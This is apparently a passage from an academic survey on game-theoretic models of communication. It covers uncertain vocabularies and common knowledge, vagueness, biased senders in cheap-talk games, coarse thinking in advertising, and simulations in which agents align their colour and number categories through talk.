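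Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, combines both limits in an agent's language type, which consists of the set of messages the agent can send and a partition of all messages that groups those it cannot tell apart. In one example, a physician uses only medical terms and a lawyer uses only legal ones, and each understands the other's terms with probability 2/3. A physician who does not understand legal terms can still tell that the lawyer has used one, but not which one.

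Blume calls this *non-understanding* and distinguishes it from *misunderstanding*, in which the listener tells the messages apart but gets them wrong. To represent misunderstanding, the language type needs two functions that may involve chance. One turns the message the speaker intends into the message she sends, and the other turns the message the listener receives into the one he thinks he received. The speaker and listener each know only their own version of the message, and not the one that was actually sent.

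In the lantern game, suppose Revere reads one lantern as two, or two as one, with probability *e*. If he acts on what he thinks he saw, he is right with probability 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1/2 his reading carries no information, as if he could not tell the signals apart, so non-understanding is the limiting case of misreading.

The lead pilot over Iraq misunderstood "tally two" in roughly this sense. But an agent in Blume's equilibrium knows how often he misreads and can allow for it, for example by checking. The model does not cover a listener who has never considered that he might be wrong. It also keeps language types fixed throughout the game, so nobody learns new words by talking.

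### Enough words, but no common knowledge

In the cases so far, an agent lacked a word or could not recognise one. Communication can also fail when both agents know that the sender has enough words, if this is not *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

Suppose the sexton has lanterns in two of three colours, white, red and green, with each pair equally likely. Two colours are enough to report two states, and it is common knowledge that he has two. But Revere has to decide what each colour means without knowing which colours the sexton has. At least two of the three colours must share a meaning. With probability 1/3 the sexton has exactly those two, and then Revere can only guess. The defenders go to the right place with probability

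2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

If it were common knowledge which two colours the sexton had, the two men could give each colour its own meaning, and the defenders would always go to the right place.

*Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) shows that this kind of loss can be unavoidable in equilibrium even when both sides know that the sender has enough messages to convey everything that matters. Having more messages than that minimum can restore efficiency. Blume's *rich-language condition* requires the sender to have many messages relative to the number of situations she believes the receiver thinks she might be in, where a situation includes both what she knows and which messages she has. When the condition holds, some equilibrium gives the best outcome in every case. Weaker conditions are enough if the agents care only about the average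 outcome, as judged before anyone learns anything.

Spare words help because several words can then share a meaning. If there are four colours and any one of them may be missing, white and red can both mean land, and green and blue can both mean sea, so the sexton always has at least one colour for each meaning.

A counting argument extends this to any list of *K* possible vocabularies, provided each contains at least *K* + 1 colours. If one colour from each vocabulary is chosen to mean land, at most *K* colours are used, so every vocabulary has at least one colour left, and all the remaining colours can mean sea. With *n* states instead of two, (*n* − 1)*K* + 1 words in each vocabulary are enough by the same reasoning. This number grows with the number of vocabularies the receiver has to allow for, even when each message is easy to understand.

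The receiver may also know the sender's vocabulary without her knowing that he knows it. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, illustrate this with a customer in a hardware store. She wants a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws, each with equal probability. She can always say "a saw", and she may also know the term "bow saw". She and the clerk both get the following payoffs:

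| Clerk shows | She wants a bow saw | She wants a hacksaw | She wants information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large selection | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A bow saw and a hacksaw | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A hacksaw | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| A bow saw | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If it is common knowledge that she knows both expressions, she should say "bow saw" only when she wants one. The clerk gives her a hacksaw when she asks for "a saw", and the average payoff is (10 + 10 + 6)/3, or about 8.67.

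Suppose instead that most customers know only the term "a saw". A clerk who hears it shows the large selection. A customer may know the term "bow saw" but doubt that the clerk realises this. Her best choice is then to say "bow saw" when she wants either kind of saw, and the clerk shows her both. The average payoff is (9 + 9 + 7)/3, or about 8.33.

Now suppose the clerk remembers from an earlier visit that she knows the term. If she thinks he has probably forgotten, she will still say "bow saw" when she wants a hacksaw, so he still has to bring out both. If she knows that he remembers, but he probably doubts that she knows he does, he will still bring out both, and she has no reason to change what she says. The same reasoning applies at every further level of knowledge, so the best equilibrium stays at 8.33 however many finite levels the two have reached, as long as each level is much less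 likely than the one before.

Blume and Board prove that if the receiver's best guess about the sender's vocabulary is almost always right, the best equilibrium still has almost the same average payoff as it would if that vocabulary were common knowledge. In the saw example, the inefficient encounters are rare because few customers know the second term. If high levels of shared knowledge are common instead, there is an equilibrium that gives a payoff of 8.67 in every situation where the clerk knows that the customer knows both expressions.

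Their example on the scale from 0 to 1 is milder still. A sender who has both words but is unsure whether the receiver knows she has both uses a cutoff of 0.549, when 0.5 would be ideal. If she knows that he knows, but he may not be sure that she does, the cutoff is 0.510. She uses the same cutoff even when he is sure, because she cannot rule out that he isn't. The loss is then 0.02086, hardly more than the minimum of 0.02083.

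These results assume common interests. When interests differ, uncertainty about the other side's uncertainty can end communication altogether, although uncertainty about vocabularies can sometimes make communication more informative.

People may also fail to reach the good equilibrium. In *Fragile Meaning*, Blume, Noussair and Ye (2021) ran a laboratory game in which the sender might or might not have certain messages with established meanings. Both sides agreed on the best action in every state, and using the messages according to their meanings was an equilibrium that gave both the highest payoff. The participants' behaviour better fitted babbling, where receivers ignore the messages. This tendency was stronger when the best action for an uninformed receiver stayed best over a wider range of beliefs. That makes sense, because a cautious receiver loses little by ignoring a doubtful message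 that would rarely have changed his action. The theory may therefore be too optimistic about uncertain vocabularies, since its reassuring results describe the best equilibrium, which people do not always reach.

### Whether vagueness can be useful

Even if the best use of an uncertain vocabulary blurs meaning, vagueness may not help communication. In *Why is Language Vague?*, an essay dating from 1999, Lipman (2025) argues that vagueness has no such benefit in standard game theory when the speaker and listener share the same interests. Lipman calls a word precise if it describes a well-defined set. "Over six feet" is precise, though less informative than an exact height. "Tall" is vague because it doesn't begin at any particular height.

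A game can represent a vague word by having the sender choose at random, so that she becomes more likely to say "tall" as height increases. By the averaging argument for common-interest games, some precise plan does at least as well, however few words there are. In Lipman's example, someone has to find Mr X among three people at an airport and can see only who is taller than whom. The best two-word language uses one word for heights below the median and the other for heights above it. The receiver then approaches the shortest or the tallest person and is right with probability 7/12, or about 58 per cent of the time. In another equilibrium, one word covers middling heights and the other covers both extremes, so a receiver who hears the second word chooses at random between the shortest and the tallest. The receiver in this equilibrium finds Mr X only about 43 per cent of the time.

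Lipman applies the same argument to several common defences of vagueness. If the sender cannot measure height exactly, she can still divide her impressions of height precisely. If "tall" has to mean different things for newborns and basketball players, each context can have its own precise boundary. If usage varies with something private and irrelevant, such as where the speaker grew up, the agents can do at least as well with a plan that ignores it.

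The last reply does not apply to Blume and Board's senders, because they cannot ignore their own vocabularies. A sender with one word cannot follow the plan of a sender with two. Lipman accepts this but notes that the sender's message is still precise about her private information as a whole. In the two-word example, the first word means exactly "either I have no other word or the number is below 0.618". It is vague only about the number, which is what the receiver wants to know. The two results are therefore compatible. Blurring is the best response to a private vocabulary, but the agents would do better with a precise language they both knew.

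Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, disagree more directly. They argue that a vague word can be strictly more informative than a precise one, and they attribute the apparent contradiction with Lipman's theorem to its definition of vagueness. For Lipman, a word's meaning comes entirely from how people use it in equilibrium, whereas Égré and Spector start from a meaning the word has independently of the game. Lipman replies that their account implicitly assumes it is harder for a speaker to report her probabilities directly. If she could divide her possible beliefs into groups and name the one hers falls into, a precise language would again do at least as well. Lipman doubts that real people have such exact beliefs, and takes the theorem as evidence that the standard models leave something out.

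A penalty on precision itself could help explain vague words. Lipman expected that penalising complexity would lead to fewer words, not vaguer ones. But the colour vocabularies that Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated to be optimal have blurred boundaries. Their measure of complexity counts the bits of information a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind, and choosing at random between two words near a boundary lowers that count. Lipman's averaging argument then fails, because a random plan can have a lower penalty than the average of the precise plans it mixes. It is much less certain that speakers actually face such a penalty, given the doubts about whether the measure captures how hard a language is to learn and use.

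## Senders with their own aims and receivers who think in coarse categories

A sender may be vague because she has too few words, or because the receiver would not believe her if she were precise. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the second case in 1982, in a game where the sender has unlimited words and both sides know how she uses them.

### How bias limits what a sender can say

As before, the state *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks a number *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)². But the sender now loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so she always wants his answer to exceed *t* by *b*, her *bias*. For example, an adviser might want a client to invest a little more than suits him. The receiver knows the size of the bias but not the state.

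Exact reports fail in this game. If *b* is 0.1 and the receiver believes whatever number he hears, the sender will add 0.1 to the true number. Once he learns to subtract 0.1, she will add 0.2, and so on. Vague words can stop this inflation, because moving up to the next word would raise his answer by more than she wants.

Suppose she divides the scale into cells with boundaries *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ = 1 and has one word for each. The receiver answers each word with the middle of its cell. At a boundary *t*ⱼ she must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, so the answer she wants, *t*ⱼ + *b*, lies halfway between the two answers she can get:

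*t*ⱼ + *b* = (*t*ⱼ₋₁ + 2*t*ⱼ + *t*ⱼ₊₁)/4.

Rearranging gives

(*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ) = (*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each cell is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *K* cells and the lowest has width *w*, they fill the scale when *Kw* + 2*bK*(*K* − 1) = 1. The lowest cell has a positive width only if

*b* < 1/(2*K*(*K* − 1)).

Two words need a bias below 1/4 and three need a bias below 1/12, so at *b* = 0.1 the sender can use two words at most. The boundary between them is at 0.3, and the receiver answers 0.15 and 0.65. With *K* words, his expected loss is

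1/(12*K*²) + *b*²(*K*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from an unbiased sender with the same number of words, and the second comes from the unequal cells. For two words and a bias of 0.1, the terms are about 0.0208 and 0.01, which gives a total loss of about 0.0308.

This vagueness hurts the sender too. Her expected loss is always his plus *b*², which here comes to about 0.0408. If she could commit to reporting the exact number, she would lose only 0.01 and he would lose nothing.

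### Telling bias from a shortage of words

An observer cannot infer the cause of the loss from its size, because the receiver also lost 0.0308 in the earlier example where he misjudged an honest sender's boundary. An observer who can see the states, words and answers has better evidence of the cause.

The boundary at 0.3 is a clue that the sender is biased, since an unbiased sender who could choose how to use two words would put it at 0.5, but custom might have fixed it at 0.3. Her choice of word between 0.3 and 0.4 is a stronger clue. At 0.35 she says "high" and the receiver answers 0.65, although "low" would have led him to answer 0.15, which is closer to the truth. A sender who shared his aims, knew how he would respond and was free to choose her words would have said "low". Every boundary has a zone like this just above it, and the zone's width equals the bias.

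The observer could also offer the sender a third word. An unbiased sender would use it to divide the scale into thirds, which would cut the loss from 0.0208 to 0.0093. A sender with a bias of 0.1 cannot give it a separate meaning in equilibrium. Blume and Board showed earlier that an unbiased sender uses every word she has in the best equilibrium, so an unused word is some evidence of bias, unless the receiver might not recognise it.

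Both clues can mislead if the sender's instrument is faulty. Förster and Riedel (2011) note in *Distorted Voronoi Languages* that a small bias can represent a slightly wrong perception instead of a conflict of interest. A well-meaning sender whose instrument reads 0.1 too high behaves exactly like a biased sender who wants answers 0.1 too high. The well-meaning sender will change her reports once someone tells her about the fault, whereas the biased sender already knows the truth. Changing the incentives also distinguishes them. A new contract that halves the bias to 0.05 lets the biased sender start using a third word, but it doesn't change the well-meaning sender's reports.

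### Bias in several dimensions

A sender may want to exaggerate one feature of the state but have no reason to distort another. Förster and Riedel study this case by adding a bias vector **m**, with a direction as well as a size, to the Voronoi languages of Jäger and colleagues. The sender chooses the word whose answer is nearest to *t* + **m** instead of *t*, and the receiver still answers with the average of the cell.

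Choosing the answer nearest to *t* + **m** is the same as shifting all the answers by −**m** and choosing the one nearest to *t*. The cells are therefore still Voronoi cells, and still convex under ordinary distance, but the shifted answers generate them instead of the receiver's actual answers. Förster and Riedel prove that these *distorted Voronoi languages* are exactly the strict equilibria, provided they use every word. Such an equilibrium exists for any given number of words if the bias is small enough.

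When the sender has two words for points on a square, the direction of the bias can matter more than its size. Suppose the words divide the square into left and right. The boundary is at 1/2 − 2*m*₁, where *m*₁ is the horizontal part of the bias, so this language exists whenever *m*₁ is between −1/4 and 1/4. The vertical part can be any size, because the receiver gives both words the same vertical answer and the sender can't change it.

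If the bias is 0.1 horizontally and zero vertically, dividing the square into left and right gives the receiver an expected loss of about 0.114, while dividing it into top and bottom gives about 0.104. The two divisions would be equally good without bias, but with this bias both agents do better if they use their two words for vertical position, on which they agree. A horizontal bias of 0.3 would rule out the left-right division but would not affect the top-bottom one. Categories shaped by conflict can therefore look quite natural, and an observer might notice only that the language has no words for the disputed feature.

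### How a language barrier can help

On the single scale, a bias of 0.3 rules out communication if the sender is certain to have two words, but communication becomes possible if she might have only one. Suppose she always has "low" but lacks "high" with probability 7/52, or about 13 per cent. When she has both words, she says "low" for values below 0.133 and "high" for values above it.

If the receiver knew that the sender had both words, he would answer "low" with 0.067. At the boundary she wants 0.433, so she would much prefer 0.567, his answer to "high", and the boundary would not hold. But he cannot rule out that "low" was her only word, in which case the number averages 0.5. That possibility raises his answer to "low" to 0.3. Both answers are then 0.133 away from what she wants at the boundary, so the equilibrium holds, and his loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.07.

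Blume and Board adapted this construction from their earlier work with Kohei Kawamura on messages that sometimes get lost. They say the idea that unreliable messages can help communication goes back to an example by Roger Myerson. In it, two agents cannot communicate over a perfect channel but can by carrier pigeon, which may get lost.

A loss of 0.07 is the lowest that any *mediator* could achieve at this bias. A mediator is a neutral third party who hears the sender's report and recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that for biases up to 1/2 the receiver's expected loss under mediation is at least

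*b*(1 − *b*)/3.

The proof rests on two facts. Since the receiver answers with the average state, the sender's expected loss is his plus *b*². And since she makes the best report she can in every state, her loss in state 0 and the average answer in each state together determine her losses everywhere else. Combining the two gives

receiver's loss = [*b*(1 − *b*) + *L*₀]/3,

where *L*₀ is the sender's loss in state 0. The best scheme therefore gives her exactly the answer she wants, *b*, when the state is 0. Ordinary talk at a bias of 0.1 misses this slightly, because she wants 0.1 and gets 0.15. Her loss of 0.0025 there accounts for the whole difference between 0.0308 and the bound of 0.0300.

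| Bias | Most words in use | Loss with ordinary talk | Lowest loss with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |

Blume and Board's method needs three words to reach the bound at 0.1. The sender always has "low", but with probability 1/126 she lacks "middle" and "high". When she has all three, she says "low" below 0.04, "middle" between 0.04 and 0.32, and "high" above 0.32, and the receiver answers 0.10, 0.18 and 0.66 respectively. The slight doubt about her vocabulary allows a small extra category at the bottom of the scale.

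A limit on the receiver's understanding can have the same effect when the bias is below 1/8. Suppose the sender switches words at 0.2 and 0.4, and the receiver can tell "middle" from "high" with probability 5/9. If he can, he answers "middle" with 0.3 and "high" with 0.7. If he cannot, he answers both with 0.6. A sender who sees 0.19 would like the answer 0.29. "Middle" might get her 0.3, but it might also get her 0.6, so she does better with "low", which always gets 0.1. The receiver's expected loss is again 0.0300.

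At such small biases, the agents can reach the bound without a language barrier. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that they can do this by talking in two rounds and using randomly chosen messages to decide whether the sender will say more. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no finite conversation reaches the bound when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2, so private vocabularies can help in that range. The receiver does better still if he commits to letting the sender choose any number up to 1 − *b*, which reduces his loss at a bias of 0.1 to about 0.0087.

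Giovannoni and Xiong (2019), in *Communication under language barriers*, extend the comparison to any payoffs. They prove that there is always a language barrier whose best equilibrium gives at least as much welfare as any equilibrium with noisy messages, and therefore as any with ordinary cheap talk. Sometimes it gives strictly more. They also show that, even with a barrier, the agents can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the game without one if the sender can send a message with several parts.

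These theorems concern well-chosen barriers and equilibria. In practice, nobody chooses the probability that an adviser lacks a word, and the agents could still babble. But the results refute the assumption that removing a language barrier always helps, because at a bias of 0.3, giving the sender a complete and commonly known vocabulary would end communication.

### Misunderstood signals in a game of Chicken

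The benefit can also arise when neither side has any information about the state and the agents only need to coordinate. Blume uses the physician and the lawyer, Pam and Leo, who each understand the other's professional terms with probability 2/3. Each of them must yield or insist, and the payoffs are those of a game called Chicken (Pam's come first):

| | Leo yields | Leo insists |
|---|---|---|
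| Pam yields | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Pam insists | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both understand everything and share the gains equally, public talk can give them at most 3.5 each. Each picks one of two messages at random, and they speak at the same time. Two of the four combinations mean that Pam insists and Leo yields, and the other two mean the reverse, so neither can influence the outcome alone.

With limited understanding, a person who cannot read the other's message does not know who won the draw, and yields. If that person should have insisted, both yield, which is the best outcome for the pair. Each of the three outcomes other than mutual insistence has probability 1/3, so the average payoff rises to 11/3, or about 3.67.

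At these probabilities, a person who did not understand would do equally well by yielding or insisting. If each understood the other less than two-thirds of the time, such a person would do better to insist, and the scheme would break down. If they understood each other more often, the scheme would still work, but the average would fall back towards 3.5.

### A sender who knows only average reactions

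Blume and Board's agents may lack words, but they know how each message is used in equilibrium. The economist Philippe Jehiel did not assume this knowledge in his 2005 model. In an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, an agent groups the situations in which others act into categories, knows only the average behaviour within each category, and chooses the best response to that average.

*Partial Language Competence* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2019) applies the idea to messages. It describes a French tourist in China who can point to any dish on a menu he cannot read. If three-quarters of the dishes the restaurant serves are rice and a quarter are noodles, he expects those odds whichever item he points to. Under Blume and Board's approach, he could not point to an unfamiliar item.

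Suppose there are two equally likely states, good and bad. The sender gets 1 if the receiver accepts a proposal, so she wants him to accept in either state. Accepting gives him 1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, and refusing gives both of them 0. If the sender knows how he reacts to each message, she will send whichever message makes him accept, regardless of the state, so he learns nothing from it and refuses.

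Now suppose she has two messages and understands neither. She sends the first in the good state and the second in the bad state, and he accepts only after the first. She knows that he accepts half the time but not what prompts it, so she sees no reason to switch. Both agents average 1/2 instead of 0. The example is fragile, though, because she also has no reason to vary her message with the state, and she would start to lie as soon as she noticed which message worked.

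When senders understand only some technical terms, their incentives are more definite if better-informed senders understand more of them. Suppose job candidates have six equally likely levels of ability, and there are six terms of rising difficulty. Each candidate understands the terms up to her own level, so a candidate of ability 3 understands terms 1 to 3. The recruiter understands all six, and every candidate wants the recruiter to estimate her ability as highly as possible.

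In one of Hagenbach and Koessler's equilibria, candidates of ability 4 or more all use term 4. Weaker candidates bluff, choosing at random among the terms they do not understand. Working through Bayes' rule gives the recruiter's estimates:

| Term | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ability | 1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Terms 5 and 6 make a worse impression than term 4 because only bluffers use them. A candidate of ability 3 knows that term 3 will get her an estimate of 1.6 and that the harder terms get 3.8 on average, so she picks one of the harder terms at random. But she will average only 2.9, because most people who use a hard term successfully are strong candidates who knew which one to choose.

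If weak candidates could not use the harder terms at all, using one would prove ability. The game would then be a disclosure game, like the earlier one about product quality, and it would have an equilibrium in which every candidate reveals their ability. Whether a receiver can trust technical language therefore depends on whether outsiders cannot use it at all or can use it but cannot predict its effect.

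For the sender with a bias *b* of 0.1, the same kind of ignorance encourages honesty. Messages are now numbers, and a sender in state *t* understands only those up to *t*. Hagenbach and Koessler find an equilibrium in which the sender reports the exact state if it is below 1 − 4*b*, which is 0.6 here, and says "0.6" in every higher state. The receiver answers "0.6" with 0.8. In state 0.5, the sender would like the answer 0.6 but does not know which message would get it. As far as she knows, a higher number would probably get her 0.8, so she tells the truth.

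The receiver's expected loss is then (4*b*)³/12, or about 0.0053, less than a fifth of the lowest loss a mediator could achieve. The mediation bound does not apply here because it assumes that the sender knows how each report affects her payoff. When the bias exceeds about 0.22, the best mediator does better, and at 0.25 the sender's ignorance no longer helps.

With common interests, partial understanding can do harm, as private vocabularies can. A receiver who understands no messages learns nothing. But Hagenbach and Koessler prove that, in every equilibrium of their model, the receiver acts as a rational agent with some correct information about the state would act. He may learn little, but on average he cannot do worse than he would have done in silence. (The published version, *Cheap talk with coarse understanding* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2020), deals only with the sender's understanding.)

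### Receivers who carry beliefs between situations

That protection disappears when the receiver's categories cover whole situations. Alberto Culver advertised its Natural Silk Shampoo with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman conceded that "silk doesn't really do anything for hair". Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (2008), explain the slogan's appeal by supposing that people evaluate shampoo and hair with the same mental model, so they take silk as a good sign in shampoo because silkiness is a good sign in hair.

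In their model the receiver knows which situation he is in but cannot keep what he believes about it separate from what he believes about others in the same category. After message *m*, his estimate of quality in situation 0, which he groups with situation 1, is

*p*₀E[*q* | *m*, situation 0] + *p*₁E[*q* | *m*, situation 1],

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of the two situations in the category. Suppose "silky" rather than "not silky" adds 10 points to the expected quality of hair, silk adds nothing to shampoo, and judging hair makes up 30 per cent of the category. Adding silk then raises the receiver's estimate of the shampoo by 3 points, and the firm gains by doing it if it costs less than those 3 points are worth. Mullainathan and colleagues call this *transference*.

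The slogan was true by everyone's meaning of "silk", so a rule against false statements would not have stopped it. In the main version of the model, a receiver who understands exactly when the firm adds silk makes the same estimate as one who takes every claim at face value, because his mistake is about what silk implies. He needs a finer category, and he is more likely to have one for products he thinks about often. The model therefore predicts that uninformative advertising will work best for purchases people think little about.

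A message can also change which category the receiver uses. Mullainathan and colleagues call this *framing*. For decades Avis advertised its car rentals with the words "We are number two. We try harder." Customers already knew that Avis was behind its rival Hertz, but Avis used the slogan to present itself as an underdog instead of a loser. A sender may even withhold good news if mentioning it would bring an unhelpful category to mind.

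Some psychological evidence supports the assumption that people think in coarse categories. In a study by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, people estimated average temperatures on 48 days of the year. They underestimated the differences between days in the same month and overestimated those between days in neighbouring months. In an experiment by Gregory Carpenter, Rashi Glazer and Kent Nakamoto, people preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after learning that this feature was irrelevant.

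The market evidence is less clear. Mullainathan and colleagues compared the prices of two cheap Californian wines from the same producer, one labelled "Burgundy" and the other "Delicious Red". The "Burgundy" contained no pinot noir, the grape used in red wine from Burgundy. It cost more in 27 of 48 shops and less in two, with an average difference of 73 cents on a price of about 12 dollars. Mullainathan and colleagues acknowledge that the "Burgundy" might have been a better wine for some other reason.

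Their main test used financial advertisements from the American magazines *Business Week* (1,469) and *Money* (4,971) from roughly 1994 to 2003. They argue that past returns make a fund look like an opportunity to grab, while an advertisement without them makes it look like professional advice. They predict that presenting a fund as an opportunity should be attractive only when the market has been rising. About 60 per cent of the advertisements for stock funds mentioned the funds' past returns, and in both magazines that share had a correlation of more than 0.7 with recent market returns.

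Funds may have stopped advertising returns after the market fell because they had nothing good to report. To rule this out, Mullainathan and colleagues looked at T. Rowe Price, the most frequent advertiser in the sample. Many of its funds beat the market in 2001 and 2002, yet its advertisements mentioning returns almost disappeared. But so did its advertisements for stock funds in general. The data on this one company don't establish whether it was avoiding an unhelpful frame or just saw little point in advertising shares to people who had recently lost money on them.

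In later laboratory work on a related theory, the persuader has a more active role. An adviser who may gain by misleading an investor proposes a story to explain a company's past results, and the researchers measure how well the story fits the data and how far it changes the investor's beliefs. This design tests whether people adopt interpretations offered to them, but it does not directly test whether they carry beliefs from hair to shampoo on their own.

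## How agents with different categories learn to understand each other

Most of the models so far keep each agent's categories fixed, but people can repair misunderstandings. To do this, they have to notice that something went wrong, find out where their usage differs, and then change a word, change a category or add a word.

### From a failure to a repair

Agents need feedback to detect a misunderstanding. *The Power of Babel* (Koçak and Puranam, 2024) gives the example of a leader who announces that the firm will be "more competitive". One subordinate takes this to rule out cooperation with rivals, and another does not. They may never find out that they disagree if they have separate jobs, but if they work together, they will find out when one cancels an alliance that the other is still planning.

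Agents are slow to discover small differences between their categories. If "high" begins at 0.5 for one agent and at 0.6 for the other, they have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of agreeing on all ten numbers picked at random between 0 and 1.

Once two agents suspect that their categories differ, they can find the difference quickly by choosing their questions. The receiver can repeatedly ask how the sender would classify the number in the middle of the range where her boundary might lie. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to less than 0.01. If he waits for random examples instead, the gap around her boundary averages about 2/(*n* + 1) after *n* examples, so he needs about 200 examples for similar precision.

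What the agents should do next depends on the difference. In the earlier number-guessing example, where her boundary was at 0.5 and he thought it was at 0.7, the expected loss was 0.0308.

| Repair | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| He learns her boundary | 0.0208 |
| She adopts his boundary | 0.0308 |
| They call everything from 0.5 to 0.7 "middle" | 0.0133 |

If she adopts his boundary, they agree perfectly but do no better than before, because 0.7 is a poor place to divide the scale. They do best with the new word, which also requires only a small change in how they use the old ones. She stops calling the disputed numbers "high" and he stops calling them "low", but neither has to use an old word for numbers it didn't already cover.

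Koçak and Puranam distinguish differences in labels from differences in categories. In one company, designers and assemblers both used the word "slide", but for different components, so either group could have solved the problem by changing a word. Differences in categories are harder to fix. In a study by Keller and Loewenstein, Chinese participants counted competition within a work group as a sign of cooperation, while American participants counted it as the opposite. Koçak and Puranam also cite research on contract disputes, where most problems come from differences in categories because the parties have usually agreed on terminology when drawing up the contract.

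Two agents with identical codes can still misunderstand each other if a word has several meanings. According to Snook's book on the helicopter accident, "engage" could mean intercepting an aircraft to look at it or shooting at it. The speaker then has to give more context, but neither agent has to change its code.

### Colour categories that develop through talk

Agents can also develop their categories and words together. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme simulated populations of ten agents that started with no categories or words and had to learn to talk about 1,269 colour chips.

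Each agent first played a game alone. It saw four chips, one of which was the topic, and had to find a category that fitted the topic but none of the other chips. If it failed, it created a new category centred on the topic or extended an existing one. After 1,000 games the agents succeeded almost every time, but they had formed different categories.

Steels and Belpaeme then added a guessing game for two players:

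1. The speaker and the hearer see the same four chips, but only the speaker knows which one is the topic.
2. The speaker finds a category that singles out the topic and says the word it links most strongly to that category. If it has no word, it invents one.
3. The hearer finds the category it links most strongly to the word and points to the chip that fits best.
4. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken its rivals. If not, they weaken it by 0.1, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer links the word to a category that picks it out.

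A new link starts with a strength of 0.5. Success also reinforces the category itself, so talking affects how the agents divide up the colours as well as what they call them.

Steels and Belpaeme found that communication succeeded in up to 90 per cent of games. They also measured the average distance between agents' sets of categories, where zero means the sets are identical. Within a population, the distance was 9.2 to 9.9 without language and 0.3 to 0.6 with it. Agents from different populations were still 3.8 to 6.1 apart, even though they had faced the same task. Each population had settled on one of many workable solutions, so agents from different populations would have had to start the repair process again to understand each other.

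Agents that formed their colour categories alone before learning words could not communicate well afterwards, because their categories were too different. The categories were more alike when the colours came from photographs of landscapes or streets instead of being evenly spread. Large differences remained, however, so a shared environment was not enough to align the agents' categories.

Newcomers could learn the existing system. When Steels and Belpaeme replaced agents with untrained ones at a moderate rate, communication remained stable, but it became unstable when they replaced one agent in a population of five every 20 games.

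However, all these agents saw colours identically. In *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson objects that the model leaves out much of the important variation among people. The simulations show that talking can align the categories of agents with the same colour vision, which is an easier problem than aligning those of agents who see differently.

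### Shared words over private categories

In a later model, the agents' words become much more alike than their private categories. In *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto used a scale from 0 to 1 instead of colour chips. Each of their 100 agents began with one category covering the whole scale.

In a typical game, the speaker and hearer see two numbers, and the speaker must name one of them. If both numbers fall in the same category, she splits that category halfway between them. Each half keeps the old words and gets a new one. She then says a word for the category that contains her number, and the hearer guesses which number she means. If he is right, both agents delete every other word for that category. If he is wrong or does not know the word, she points to the number and he adds the word to his own category for it.

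At first the agents invent many words for similar categories and rarely understand each other. Then most of the synonyms disappear, and the agents begin to understand each other. In a second phase, described in *Aging in language dynamics* (2011), words spread to neighbouring categories.

Puglisi and colleagues call the mechanism "word contagion". Suppose the speaker calls everything just above 0.50 "blue", but the hearer's "blue" category starts at 0.52. When she calls 0.51 "blue", he adds the word to the category below his boundary. If this happens again before another game confirms the old name, "blue" becomes that category's only name. He still distinguishes numbers on either side of 0.52 but now calls both "blue", so the boundary on which they differed no longer affects what they say.

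After about 500 games per agent, communication succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in every simulation and more than 90 per cent in most. The agents' private categories typically scored only 0.6 to 0.7 on a measure where 1 means identical boundaries, while the boundaries between words scored more than 0.9.

A simple calculation explains how they could succeed with such different private categories. Suppose everyone divides the scale into *m* equally wide words. Two random numbers fall under the same word with probability 1/*m*, and then the hearer has to guess. He is right with probability

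1 − 1/(2*m*),

which is 90 per cent for five words and 95 per cent for ten. Success at this game is therefore evidence of shared words, but says little about whether the agents draw the same distinctions in private. A receiver who needed one of those finer distinctions could not get it from the words.

The number of words stayed small even when the agents could distinguish very close numbers. Puglisi and colleagues think this explains why languages have few basic colour terms. *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) argues that the gap between many private categories and few words is probably an artefact of the rules, which let agents lose words but never private categories. However, *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reports that when the agents have human sensitivity to differences in hue, their vocabularies match the statistics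 of the World Color Survey. The match supports the model's account of where word boundaries fall, but it cannot confirm what the model implies about private categories, because the survey data contain only names.

### Why unlearning is harder than learning

The agents in these games start with no code to unlearn, but Koçak and Puranam (2022), in *Separated by a Common Language*, simulated agents who already have different codes and need to converge on one. The main difficulty was unlearning the old codes rather than learning new ones. The most severe problems came from *code clashes*, in which the two codes link the same labels and things in different ways.

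Under Steels and Belpaeme's rule, a hearer learns a new word faster than a new meaning for a word it already knows. If it does not know a word, it stores a link of strength 0.5 after one failure and can understand the word the next time. If it already links the word to another category with a strength of 1, the first failure leaves the old link at 0.9 and the new one at 0.5, so the hearer makes the same mistake again. If each failure weakens the old link by 0.1 and does not change the new one, the two links are equal only after five failures. Meanwhile, every successful conversation with a member of the hearer's own group strengthens the old link again.

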